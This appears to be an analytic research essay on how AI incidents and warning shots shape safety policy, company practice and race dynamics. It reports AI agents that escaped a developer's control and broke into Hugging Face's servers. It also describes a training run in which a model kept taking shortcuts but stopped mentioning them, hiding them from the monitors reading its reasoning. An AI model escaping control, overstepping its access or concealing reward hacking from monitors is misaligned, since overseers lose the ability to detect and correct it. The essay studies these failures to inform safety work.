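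The Hugging Face attack has become a test case for AI regulation in the United States. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) covers a November forum where scholars discussed how the government should respond to the attack. Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. None had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

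The proposals differ in how they would treat a case like the Hugging Face attack. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but OpenAI never meant to release its prototype. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, fits the attack much better because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

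Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is how long Gan's full-speed takeoff lasts.

The table shows how far each response had gone.

| Response | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down the prototype and restricts its research systems | Done |
| OpenAI staff pause activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Company policy |
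| OpenAI builds a tool to halt tests across the company | In development in August |
| OpenAI publishes cases of misbehavior | Under way, 19 cases by mid-October |
| Australia requires companies to report AI incidents | Under consideration, with legislation planned for 2027 |
| Australia creates an AI regulator | Planned |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |

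The companies changed their practice within days or weeks, but OpenAI can reverse its policies at any time, and its rivals don't have to adopt them. The governments were still mostly making plans after several months. It is too early to conclude that they failed, since the Oil Pollution Act took much longer.

### What would have happened anyway?

A precaution can follow an incident without being a result of it. In Australia, for example, Albanese had already announced a new Office of AI in July, before OpenAI found the Medicare breach, as an expert commenting for Scimex, an Australian science news service, pointed out at the time. Information Age describes the breach as giving the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation. The breach may have made the planned laws stricter or more likely to pass, but it should not be credited with all of them.

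The day after the disclosure became news, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the new laws might require companies to report breaches. That provision is easier to connect to the incident because it addresses a failure the breach had just exposed.

OpenAI says that many of its methods for making models behave better were in development well before the Hugging Face attack, and that it is now applying them more widely. The attack probably sped up this work rather than starting it. But OpenAI would have had no reason to shut down the prototype or remove the software library from its research systems if the agents had not misused them. These specific repairs are the clearest effects of the attack, though they may do the least to prevent other kinds of failure.

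OpenAI kept developing powerful models after the attack. It had never planned to release the prototype, and by December it had publicly released the Astra models that its report had described as coming next. OpenAI may have lost some research along with the prototype, but the attack does not seem to have led to anything like the long pauses in Gan's models of extinction risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement followed a summer of incidents, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The incidents might still have made it easier to defend to employees and investors, but there is no good reason to attribute the whole delay to them.

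The delay may also barely slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modeled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue in the meantime. By Gan's figures, if a takeoff carries a 75% risk, postponing it by two or three days would lower that risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. What Anthropic learns about security and alignment during the six weeks could be worth much more than the delay itself.

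### Deciding on a response in advance

People could avoid some of these delays by agreeing beforehand how to respond to an incident. Anthropic has privately promoted a draft bill of this kind, which Politico obtained in October. The bill would let the US government block a model that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the bill defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

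The government could act before 50 people died, but only if it showed that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarizes a Politico report, lists three kinds of danger that would qualify: the release of a biological weapon, a catastrophic cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control. An outside monitor who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would decide whether to take the evidence to a federal judge. The judge would make the final decision.

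People can agree on a fixed trigger while they are calm and before they know which company it will affect. After an incident, investigators would only have to establish whether it met the agreed conditions, which is easier than settling what the incident shows about AI in general. Companies could prepare for the consequences, and officials would have a procedure ready while public attention was still high. A trigger could also protect companies from a panicked government that wanted to ban harmless systems.

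Critics of Anthropic's draft bill mostly object to where it sets the threshold for intervention. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the threshold an "absurdly high bar" and argued that the bill would leave people less safe than no bill. Nate Soares and several others warned that the draft would weaken existing safeguards. Unlike the three congressional proposals, it would stop states from enforcing tougher safety laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came from existing California law and that the government would keep its other powers, but he accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds.

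Cimino's reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A definition that works well for deciding which risks a company has to plan for may work badly for deciding when the government can step in.

Neither of the summer's break-ins would clearly have met the draft's test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their developer's control, but they did not put 50 lives in imminent danger, and no one has reported damage approaching $1 billion. The procedure would probably also have been too slow. The agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers about 77 hours after they reached the internet on July 8. A monitor who spotted them immediately could still have taken 72 hours to file a report, which would have left the officials and the judge less than five hours to act. In fact, nobody at OpenAI understood what was happening until after the attack.

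OpenAI's 30-minute rule also sets a trigger in advance, but it requires staff to pause unless they can show that an alert is false. Anthropic's draft would instead let a model continue unless the government could show that a catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI's rule would apply to an alert like the one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in.

The two triggers differ partly because they interrupt different things. If a pause costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is greater than

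C/L.

If halting a test for a day costs $100,000 and could prevent $100 million of damage, a one-in-1,000 chance of that damage is enough to justify halting it. Blocking a widely used model might cost $1 billion. If the possible damage were also $1 billion, only certainty would justify blocking it, but if the damage could reach $100 billion, a 1% chance would be enough. For extinction, the chance needed would be far lower still. A rule based only on whether the damage would exceed $1 billion and is imminent doesn't account for these differences.

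A better system might have several triggers. A company could halt a single test after a suspicious alert and stop running a model if there was evidence that it had escaped its restrictions. Evidence of a danger shared by many models could lead to a wider pause. The early steps would cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, so the company could take them without proof that a catastrophe was approaching. But the early triggers would also produce many false alarms, and staff who had dismissed 50 of them might not examine the next one carefully.

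## When does surviving a failure make people less careful?

A failure that does no harm can make people less careful, much as staff who have dismissed many false alarms may ignore a real one. If an AI system escapes its restrictions and does no harm, the developer might tighten the restrictions or might decide that escapes are harmless. People can mistake luck for safety, get used to small failures, or repair a problem in a way that only hides it. A warning with one of these effects could leave humanity in more danger than no warning, meaning that q₁ is higher than q₀ in the four-state model.

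### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager in a story about a mission. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

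Further experiments tested what people do after a near miss. In one, students made daily decisions about operating a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. All of them received data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across the experiments, people who knew about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk that people calculate from the risk that they feel. After a near miss, people mainly felt less at risk and did not necessarily think that a failure had become less probable. An AI company could likewise publish the same risk estimate before and after an incident but act as though the danger had shrunk. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes risky choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, meaning that people give too little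 weight to how often similar events end badly.

The same team later asked about 100 people to decide whether to buy flood insurance for a new home in a hurricane-prone area. Some heard nothing about earlier near misses, some heard about one the year before, and others heard about near misses in each of the past three seasons. The researchers concluded that people who escape damage by chance then act as if the danger were smaller, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011).

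How a near miss is described can change this reaction. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held across levels of expertise and for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

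Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses from "vulnerable" ones. A homeowner who hears that a storm left the house undamaged may think the house is sturdy. If the homeowner also hears that a falling tree missed the bedroom by a meter, the same storm may seem much more dangerous. Similarly, an AI company could report that its defenses contained an escape, or that the escape ended only because the system had finished its task.

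Describing a near miss in alarming terms may only cancel the false reassurance it would otherwise give. In a later hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than either people who heard about no near miss or people who heard about one with conspicuous bad effects. This doesn't show that the alarming story made anyone more careful than no story would have. The harmless near miss seems to have made people more optimistic in general without changing their underlying willingness to take risks.

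Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. Dillon describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people there had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation had only a minor influence on their decisions. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reports that some earlier studies found farmers became more cautious after a near miss, while others found they became less cautious. The experiments therefore show that near misses can reassure people, but they don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

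### When the reassurance is justified

Feeling safer after a near miss isn't always a mistake. The expected number of disasters a year is

incidents per year × the chance that an incident becomes a disaster.

A harmless incident suggests that incidents are more common than people had thought, but also that each is less likely to end in disaster.

Suppose people expect one incident every ten years and think each has a 25% chance of becoming a disaster. They hold these views about as firmly as if they had seen one incident in ten years and one disaster in four incidents. An incident then happens within a year and does no harm. It is now as if they had seen two incidents in 11 years and one disaster in five incidents. The table shows how their estimates should change, depending on what they were unsure about.

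| | Incidents a year | Chance that one becomes a disaster | Disasters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.10 | 25% | 0.025 |
| After, if only the strength of the defenses was uncertain | 0.10 | 20% | 0.020 |
| After, if only the frequency of incidents was uncertain | 0.18 | 25% | 0.045 |
| After, if both were uncertain | 0.18 | 20% | 0.036 |

Someone who already knew how often incidents happen should be a little less worried after surviving one. Someone who was unsure about both the frequency of incidents and the strength of the defenses should trust the defenses more but expect more disasters, because incidents now look nearly twice as common. If people already have reliable odds for both, one lucky outcome should not change their estimates.

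An investigation can reveal more than the outcome alone. If the logs show that a barrier stopped an AI system from escaping, people have good reason to trust that barrier more. If the system never tried to cross it, the lack of harm gives no evidence of how strong the barrier is. A barrier that stopped one model may still fail against the next.

### How repeated failures become normal

Repetition can make a danger feel ordinary. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* reports an experiment in which people walked along a virtual plank. Only eight of 159 participants reached the edge on their first attempt, but people took greater risks as they repeated the task. When the plank appeared at ground level, 29 of 30 people in a separate group reached the edge immediately, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why most of the first group initially stopped short. Growing bolder was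 reasonable in the experiment because nobody could really fall, but an engineer who gets used to a damaged part may be in real danger.

In her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how surviving failures can make a whole organization less careful. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued against launching the shuttle the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the O-rings sealing the rocket boosters would fail. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

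*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Vaughan's account of the years before the Challenger launch. NASA knew that the shuttle's O-ring seals were eroding, and engineers had documented it openly. But the shuttle kept returning safely, and people came to see each safe return as proof that the erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times. By the end, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, whereas earlier, people who wanted to launch had to prove it was safe.

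Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. The managers were experienced and sincerely believed the launch was safe, because their organization had taught them to read the evidence that way. The process doesn't require anyone to decide that a launch is worth risking lives, so replacing the managers with more conscientious people might not have prevented the accident.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If each flight had a 4% chance of ending in disaster, 24 flights would all return safely about 38% of the time. Flights in mild weather also gave little evidence of how the seals would behave in freezing weather.

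Barkett and colleagues see the same process in other disasters. For years before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators handled minor faults with improvised fixes, which gradually became standard practice. Reforms followed the partial meltdown, but until then people had mostly learned to live with the small faults.

Boeing repeatedly expanded the powers of a software system on its 737 MAX, judging each change acceptable, and let the system rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings led the software to force down the noses of two planes, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing had offered regulators the system's good record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, even though the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

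### Are AI companies doing the same?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies work under similar conditions. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. The companies treat a release without an incident as proof that the model and its safety tests are sound, so each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release, and the companies set and enforce many of their own rules.

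There is fairly good evidence that some of these conditions exist, but much less that they are making companies more careless over time, and the paper concedes that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could also happen while companies were learning under difficult circumstances. OpenAI's behavior in the summer of 2026 fits either explanation, since staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June but stopped it after the attack on Hugging Face.

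The historical cases can't show how often normalization leads to disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which usually happens only after something terrible. Another company might tolerate minor faults for decades without a serious accident, and it would be unlikely to be studied in the same detail. A review that they cite found signs of normalization in all five industries it covered, including healthcare and rail, but that doesn't show how often normalization leads to disaster either.

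Engineers can inspect a rocket booster's O-ring and measure the erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning or a harmless quirk. That could make normalization harder to notice. AI companies also have few mature standards to depart from, whereas NASA had established procedures. If common practice becomes the standard, it is hard to tell when a company has drifted from it. On the other hand, AI companies employ substantial safety teams, and people in the field discuss these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

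To test for normalization in AI companies, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies and checking what happened before each change. Companies that are learning should revise their rules in response to new safety information. If normalization is under way, the rules should tend to loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Until somebody finds such a pattern, the analogy is a good reason to look for normalization but doesn't establish that it is happening.

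### Repairs that hide the problem

A company can take a failure seriously and still fix only the part it can see. Many AI models write out their reasoning, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

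With the penalty, anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed about 36 of every 100 shortcuts it took, compared with 11 before, yet would have thought the penalty was working well. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The result supports Carlsmith's concern that a penalty for lying might only make the lies harder to detect. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. It could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training can strengthen both habits. But this was one accidental training run, and taking a shortcut is much less serious than trying to escape. Other fixes may work better, particularly if developers know what caused the failure.

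Google needed a way to detect the shortcuts the model did not mention without relying on the model's own account. A company that repairs a flaw after a warning needs a similarly independent check. If it tests the repair with the same monitor that revealed the flaw, a clean result may mean only that the monitor no longer detects the flaw.

People also hide failures when they expect punishment. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asks executives what share of their organizations' failures deserve blame. They usually say 2% to 5%, but admit that their organizations treat 70% to 90% as blameworthy. As a result, many failures go unreported. An AI company that punished the staff responsible for every incident could receive fewer reports even if it had just as many incidents.

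### Learning from large failures

Organizations may learn much more from a failure that nobody can explain away. In 2002, insulation broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch and damaged a rocket booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. The following year, the same kind of failure destroyed *Columbia* and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

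Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used this contrast to introduce a 2010 study of more than 4,600 orbital launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They found that organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They estimated that after a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, 56% of the lessons from failure would remain after five years, and less than 1% of the lessons from success.

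The size of a failure also affected how well organizations learned from it. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). According to strategy+business, they also found that organizations learn poorly from near misses and small failures. Their research therefore agrees with Dillon and Tinsley about harmless failures, but it contradicts the idea that surviving any failure makes organizations complacent.

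The statistics have a serious problem, however. Madsen and Desai's study, like several similar ones, predicts each outcome from an organization's running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method on random data in which nobody learns anything. In a typical simulation, each of 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of failure, whatever happened before. The method still tends to find that failures make later failures less likely.

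This happens because the total of successes rises between failures while the total of failures stays the same, and each of these stretches ends with a failure. The method can therefore produce a false estimate that failures become more likely as successes accumulate. To fit the rest of the data, it then produces an estimate that each past failure makes the next one less likely. The usual tests of statistical significance are also unreliable for running totals like these, so the false pattern often looks significant.

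The same paper applies a better method to liver transplants, testing whether one operation's outcome affects the next few. It finds no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis a failed operation makes another failure more likely. Organizations may still have learned from failed launches, since surgeons differ from rocket companies and the paper does not reanalyze the launch data. But Madsen and Desai's percentages deserve little confidence. The fall in accidents per nuclear reactor after Chernobyl is better evidence that people can learn from large disasters, because it doesn't depend on their method, though it has other possible explanations.

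The loss of *Columbia* also suggests that people can learn too narrow a lesson from a disaster. NASA had already lost *Challenger* after accepting repeated damage to a different part. Seventeen years later, it again saw a fault recur without serious harm and did not investigate it properly.

### The effect on later risk

In the main example of the four-state model, the overall risk of extinction, P, was 30% with a good response to warnings and 40% if warnings were impossible. The next table changes the response, the warning rate or both. In the complacent case, a warning leaves the extinction rate at 0.02, but the safety rate falls from 0.03 to 0.02 because people neglect safety research. In the rows with hidden warnings, the warning rate is 61% lower. That figure comes from Google's training run and is used only for illustration.

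| | Warning rate | q₁ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 0.05 | 20% | 30% |
| Good response, but most warnings hidden | 0.0195 | 20% | 34% |
| Complacent response | 0.05 | 50% | 45% |
| Complacent response, with most warnings hidden | 0.0195 | 50% | 43% |

Hiding warnings does harm if people would have responded well to them. If people would have become complacent, hiding some warnings helps slightly, but correcting the response would help more. Hiding warnings could also do more damage than the table shows. If developers took the scarcity of warnings as proof of safety and built stronger systems sooner, raising the initial extinction rate from 0.02 to 0.03, P would rise to 43% even if people responded well to the remaining warnings.

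The type of warning matters too. Suppose people become complacent after a harmless near miss but respond well after a disaster. If f is the chance that the first warning is a near miss, then on average

q₁ = 20% + 30% × f.

Warnings raise the overall risk of extinction if f is more than two-thirds. It could easily be that high, since harmless failures are usually more common than disasters. But the calculation assumes that no later disaster corrects the complacency, so it overstates the harm of near misses if AI progresses slowly enough for a second warning.

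People can also learn to take near misses more seriously. A NASA study coauthored by Madsen found that staff recognized more near misses when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency, according to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies require new evidence of safety for each more capable system, however well the previous one behaved. Under such a rule, a company could not use a lucky escape to justify going ahead. They also recommend giving the authority to stop a system to someone outside the team under pressure to release it.

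## When would a disaster speed up the race?

A disaster could alarm everyone and still raise the later risk of extinction if each developer most feared a rival finishing first. David Tan, a finance researcher, analyzes such a race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whose abstract states that warning shots will fail to slow it. But in other models of the same race, a large enough danger makes it rational for developers to hold back.

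### The race to deploy first

Tan's model has two rival developers, such as the United States and China. Either can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, and the game ends when one of them deploys it. Deploying costs I. With probability π, the AI is aligned with its makers' aims and the developer that deployed it wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the AI causes a global catastrophe and each developer loses D.

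Let S be the share of the prize that goes to the developer that did not deploy. The leader, which deploys first, can expect a payoff of

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, because staying out of the race doesn't protect the follower from the leader's mistake. It therefore cancels when a developer compares leading with following:

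L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

A developer prefers to lead when this difference is positive. If the winner takes the whole prize (S = 0), the difference is positive when V exceeds I/π.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 10. Developers then deploy once the prize reaches 1.25. A leader deploying at that point gains 1 on average from the prize, pays 1 to deploy and loses 2 on average from the risk of ruin, for a net loss of 2. It has no reason to hold back, because a follower would also lose 2. A leader that deployed only when it expected to come out ahead would wait until V reached

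(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

which is 3.75. A planner who cared about both developers would count the cost of ruin twice and wait for a prize of 6.25.

When the prize is between 1.25 and 3.75, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Its width is the break-even prize minus the deployment threshold, or 2.5. (The paper subtracts them in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) If D doubles to 20, the break-even prize rises to 6.25 and the width to 5, but the deployment threshold stays at 1.25.

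In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so it compares striking with peace. With the same numbers, the prize for a successful first strike would have to reach 3.75 before striking made sense, or 6.25 if D doubled. Deterrence is missing from the AI race only because Tan assumes that a developer that waits will be ruined anyway.

### When each developer thinks it is the safer one

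The ruin terms cancel only if the AI is equally likely to be aligned whoever deploys it. If a developer trusts its own AI more than its rival's, the difference between leading and following becomes

L − F = π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival),

again assuming that the winner takes everything. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the value that a developer places on keeping a less careful rival from going first, and it grows with D. The developer now deploys once the prize passes

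(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75. With D at 10, the threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.625. With D at 20, it falls to zero, so the developer would deploy even if there were nothing to win. Learning that ruin is twice as bad as people had thought would therefore speed up this race, even though the developer considers its rival only slightly less safe.

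Both developers can believe this about each other, though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan sees the same reasoning in the AI industry. He writes that Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and that Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Such beliefs don't always make a company hurry, since Anthropic later delayed training a model.

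The premium reverses for a developer that thinks it is less safe than its rival. If it rated itself at 0.75 and its rival at 0.8, it would wait for a prize of 2 before racing if D were 10, and 2.67 if D were 20. Few companies would admit to being less safe than a rival, but a disaster might leave one unable to deny it.

### What a disaster would change

The game ends at the first deployment, so no disaster can happen within it, and a warning shot can enter only as earlier news that changes one of the numbers. Tan assumes that this news changes D, which measures how bad ruin would be. His examples are a trading system that sets off a worldwide financial crash, a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals to balance the load, and people who use a freely available model to make a new germ. He writes that such events would confirm that ruin has a nonzero probability, but that probability is 1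 − π, not D. Most people already know that extinction would be very bad, so a failure would probably change their view of how likely it is more than their view of how bad it would be.

The next table shows how different lessons would affect a developer in the example. The thresholds follow from Tan's formulas.

| What the disaster changes | The developer deploys at | It breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
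| Nothing | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Ruin looks twice as costly (D = 20) | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Both developers' AI looks less safe (π = 0.5) | 2 | 12 |
| Only the rival's AI looks less safe | any prize | 3.75 |
| Only its own AI looks less safe | 8 | 12 |

If a disaster shows that AGI from either developer has only an even chance of being aligned, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 2. Revealed misalignment therefore slows deployment somewhat, because the AI is less likely to deliver the prize, but the fear of ruin still cancels out. If the prize grows by 30% a year, it takes almost two years to rise from 1.25 to 2. The wait will be shorter if developers use the time to make their AI safer, since a higher π lowers the threshold. There will be no wait if the prize has already passed 2.

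A disaster that discredits one developer has a much larger effect. Suppose everyone concludes that the rival's π is 0.5, while the other developer's is still 0.8. The trusted developer deploys immediately, while the discredited one would wait for a prize of 8. The race ends sooner, but this may not make it more dangerous. If the rival's AI had been that unsafe all along, and either developer had been equally likely to deploy first, the chance of ruin was 35% before the disaster. It is now 20%, provided that the trusted developer is as safe as people think and doesn't cut corners in its hurry.

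A disaster's effect on the race would be far worse if each developer blamed the other's methods for it. Both would then rush to deploy, each believing it was protecting the world. An investigation whose findings both sides accepted could prevent this, although rival governments might not give investigators enough access to reach such findings.

Regulation after a disaster could also restrict the safer developer. If a strict government stopped the developer with a π of 0.8 while the one with a π of 0.5 continued, the chance of ruin would rise from 20% to 50%.

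A disaster might also reveal how far a rival has progressed. In Tan's discussion of monitoring, a leader that knows its rival is years behind can wait until deployment is worth the risk. A developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may instead release an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Monitoring could therefore slow the race early on and speed it up near the end. An accident that only a very advanced AI could have caused would similarly reveal that a rival was far along.

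Tan's full conclusion is milder than his abstract. He allows that a warning shot could work if it frightened governments into changing what developers stand to win or lose. Governments could require a developer to deposit money before deploying an AI and to forfeit it if the AI had no independent safety certificate. His formula instead assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the AI proves misaligned. Under that formula, a deposit of 5 gives a threshold of 2.5, and a deposit of 20, or twice D, would raise it to the planner's 6.25. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so he recommends the largest feasible deposit.

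Governments could also agree to share the prize. If the follower received 40% of it, the threshold would again be 6.25, and with an equal split no government would have a reason to go first, however large the prize. A disaster might slow the race by making such an agreement easier to reach, but in this model the fear it causes would not slow the race by itself.

### What if nobody deploys?

Tan compares leading only with following, so somebody always deploys. He defends this by saying that the race has already begun and that each side should take its rival's acceleration for granted. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds the possibility that neither side builds the AI and nothing happens. If winning is worth W and doom would cost D, building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below

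W/(W + D).

The limit is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to leave.

Suppose Tan's example included this possibility, with both developers getting zero if neither deploys. At a prize of 2, a developer that deploys expects to lose 1.4, so neither has a reason to break a joint pause. The same is true at every prize below 3.75. An agreement to wait would therefore be stable throughout the suicide region if each side trusted the other, and a higher D widens that region.

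The larger D is, the less trust developers need in order to wait. Suppose a developer that decides to deploy can always get in first. At a prize of 2, it loses 1.4 by deploying. By waiting, it loses 2 if its rival deploys and nothing if its rival also waits. It should therefore wait if it thinks its rival has more than a 30% chance of waiting. If a disaster doubles D, this threshold falls to 15%. Tan's assumption amounts to setting the rival's chance of waiting at zero, in which case no D is large enough to make waiting the better choice.

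Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reach a similar result for two countries that choose between cautious and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. A cautious country has a chance x, below one-half, of beating an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. Mutual caution is stable if

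c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The right side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while the other is cautious. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%, this comes to 2.4. With c at 2, both countries accelerate. If a disaster convinced them that c was 4, mutual caution would become stable, which would make an agreement possible, but the disaster wouldn't bring one about because mutual acceleration would remain stable too. A country whose rival is accelerating incurs c whatever it does, so c cancels out, as in Tan's model.

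The report also considers a race over many rounds, in which countries earn something from their AI before AGI arrives. With c still at 2, mutual caution can be stable if accelerating lowers those earnings. A loss of about 0.04 per round is enough when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but the loss must be at least 0.4 when the chance is 50%. Abraham and colleagues mention that haste might cause minor accidents and a public backlash, which would reduce the advantage of going first. If the backlash also lowered a country's pre-AGI earnings, it could support mutual caution more easily while AGI was still far off.

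### When holding back helps even if a rival races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a state may have reason to pause even if its rival doesn't. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses to work on safety has no chance of causing one, but it is less likely to win. If two states are evenly matched and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, a state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%. Because pausing lowers the risk, the choice between racing and pausing depends partly on how bad a catastrophe would be.

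The table gives the cost at which each state should pause, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. These thresholds follow from formulas in the paper's appendix. The loser gets nothing unless noted.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, with a 30% risk from racing | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Evenly matched, and a safe loser still gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
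| A state with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its rival, with a 27% chance | 2.8 | 13.4 |

(The row with a 30% risk assumes that racing gives the same advantage in speed as before. The chances in the last two rows apply when both states make the same choice.)

Suppose two evenly matched states race because they think a catastrophe would be only as bad as a safe win would be good. If a disaster convinced them that a catastrophe would be three times as bad, a joint pause would become stable. At ten times as bad, each would pause whatever the other did. A joint pause would also become stable if the disaster left their view of a catastrophe unchanged but showed that racing was twice as risky as they had thought.

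The state that is behind needs a much bigger scare than the leader before it will pause, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. At a cost of 1, both race. If a disaster raises the cost to 3, the leader pauses and its rival doesn't, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The rival's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%, because the leader, still the more likely winner, is now being careful.

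In Gan's model, by contrast, the risk could rise if only the leader held back. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger ends when one state wins, but they acknowledge that the loser might later build its own dangerous AI. They also assume that each state can choose a single policy, whereas a real government has to win elections and satisfy companies.

### Which assumptions fit a real disaster?

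These models differ mainly in what a country gains by holding back. In Tan's model it gains nothing, in Abraham and colleagues' it gains if its rival holds back too, and in Roussel and colleagues' it may gain regardless. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, racing toward it would increase the risks of losing control of the AI and of war between great powers. A rival that expected to lose everything might act to prevent it.

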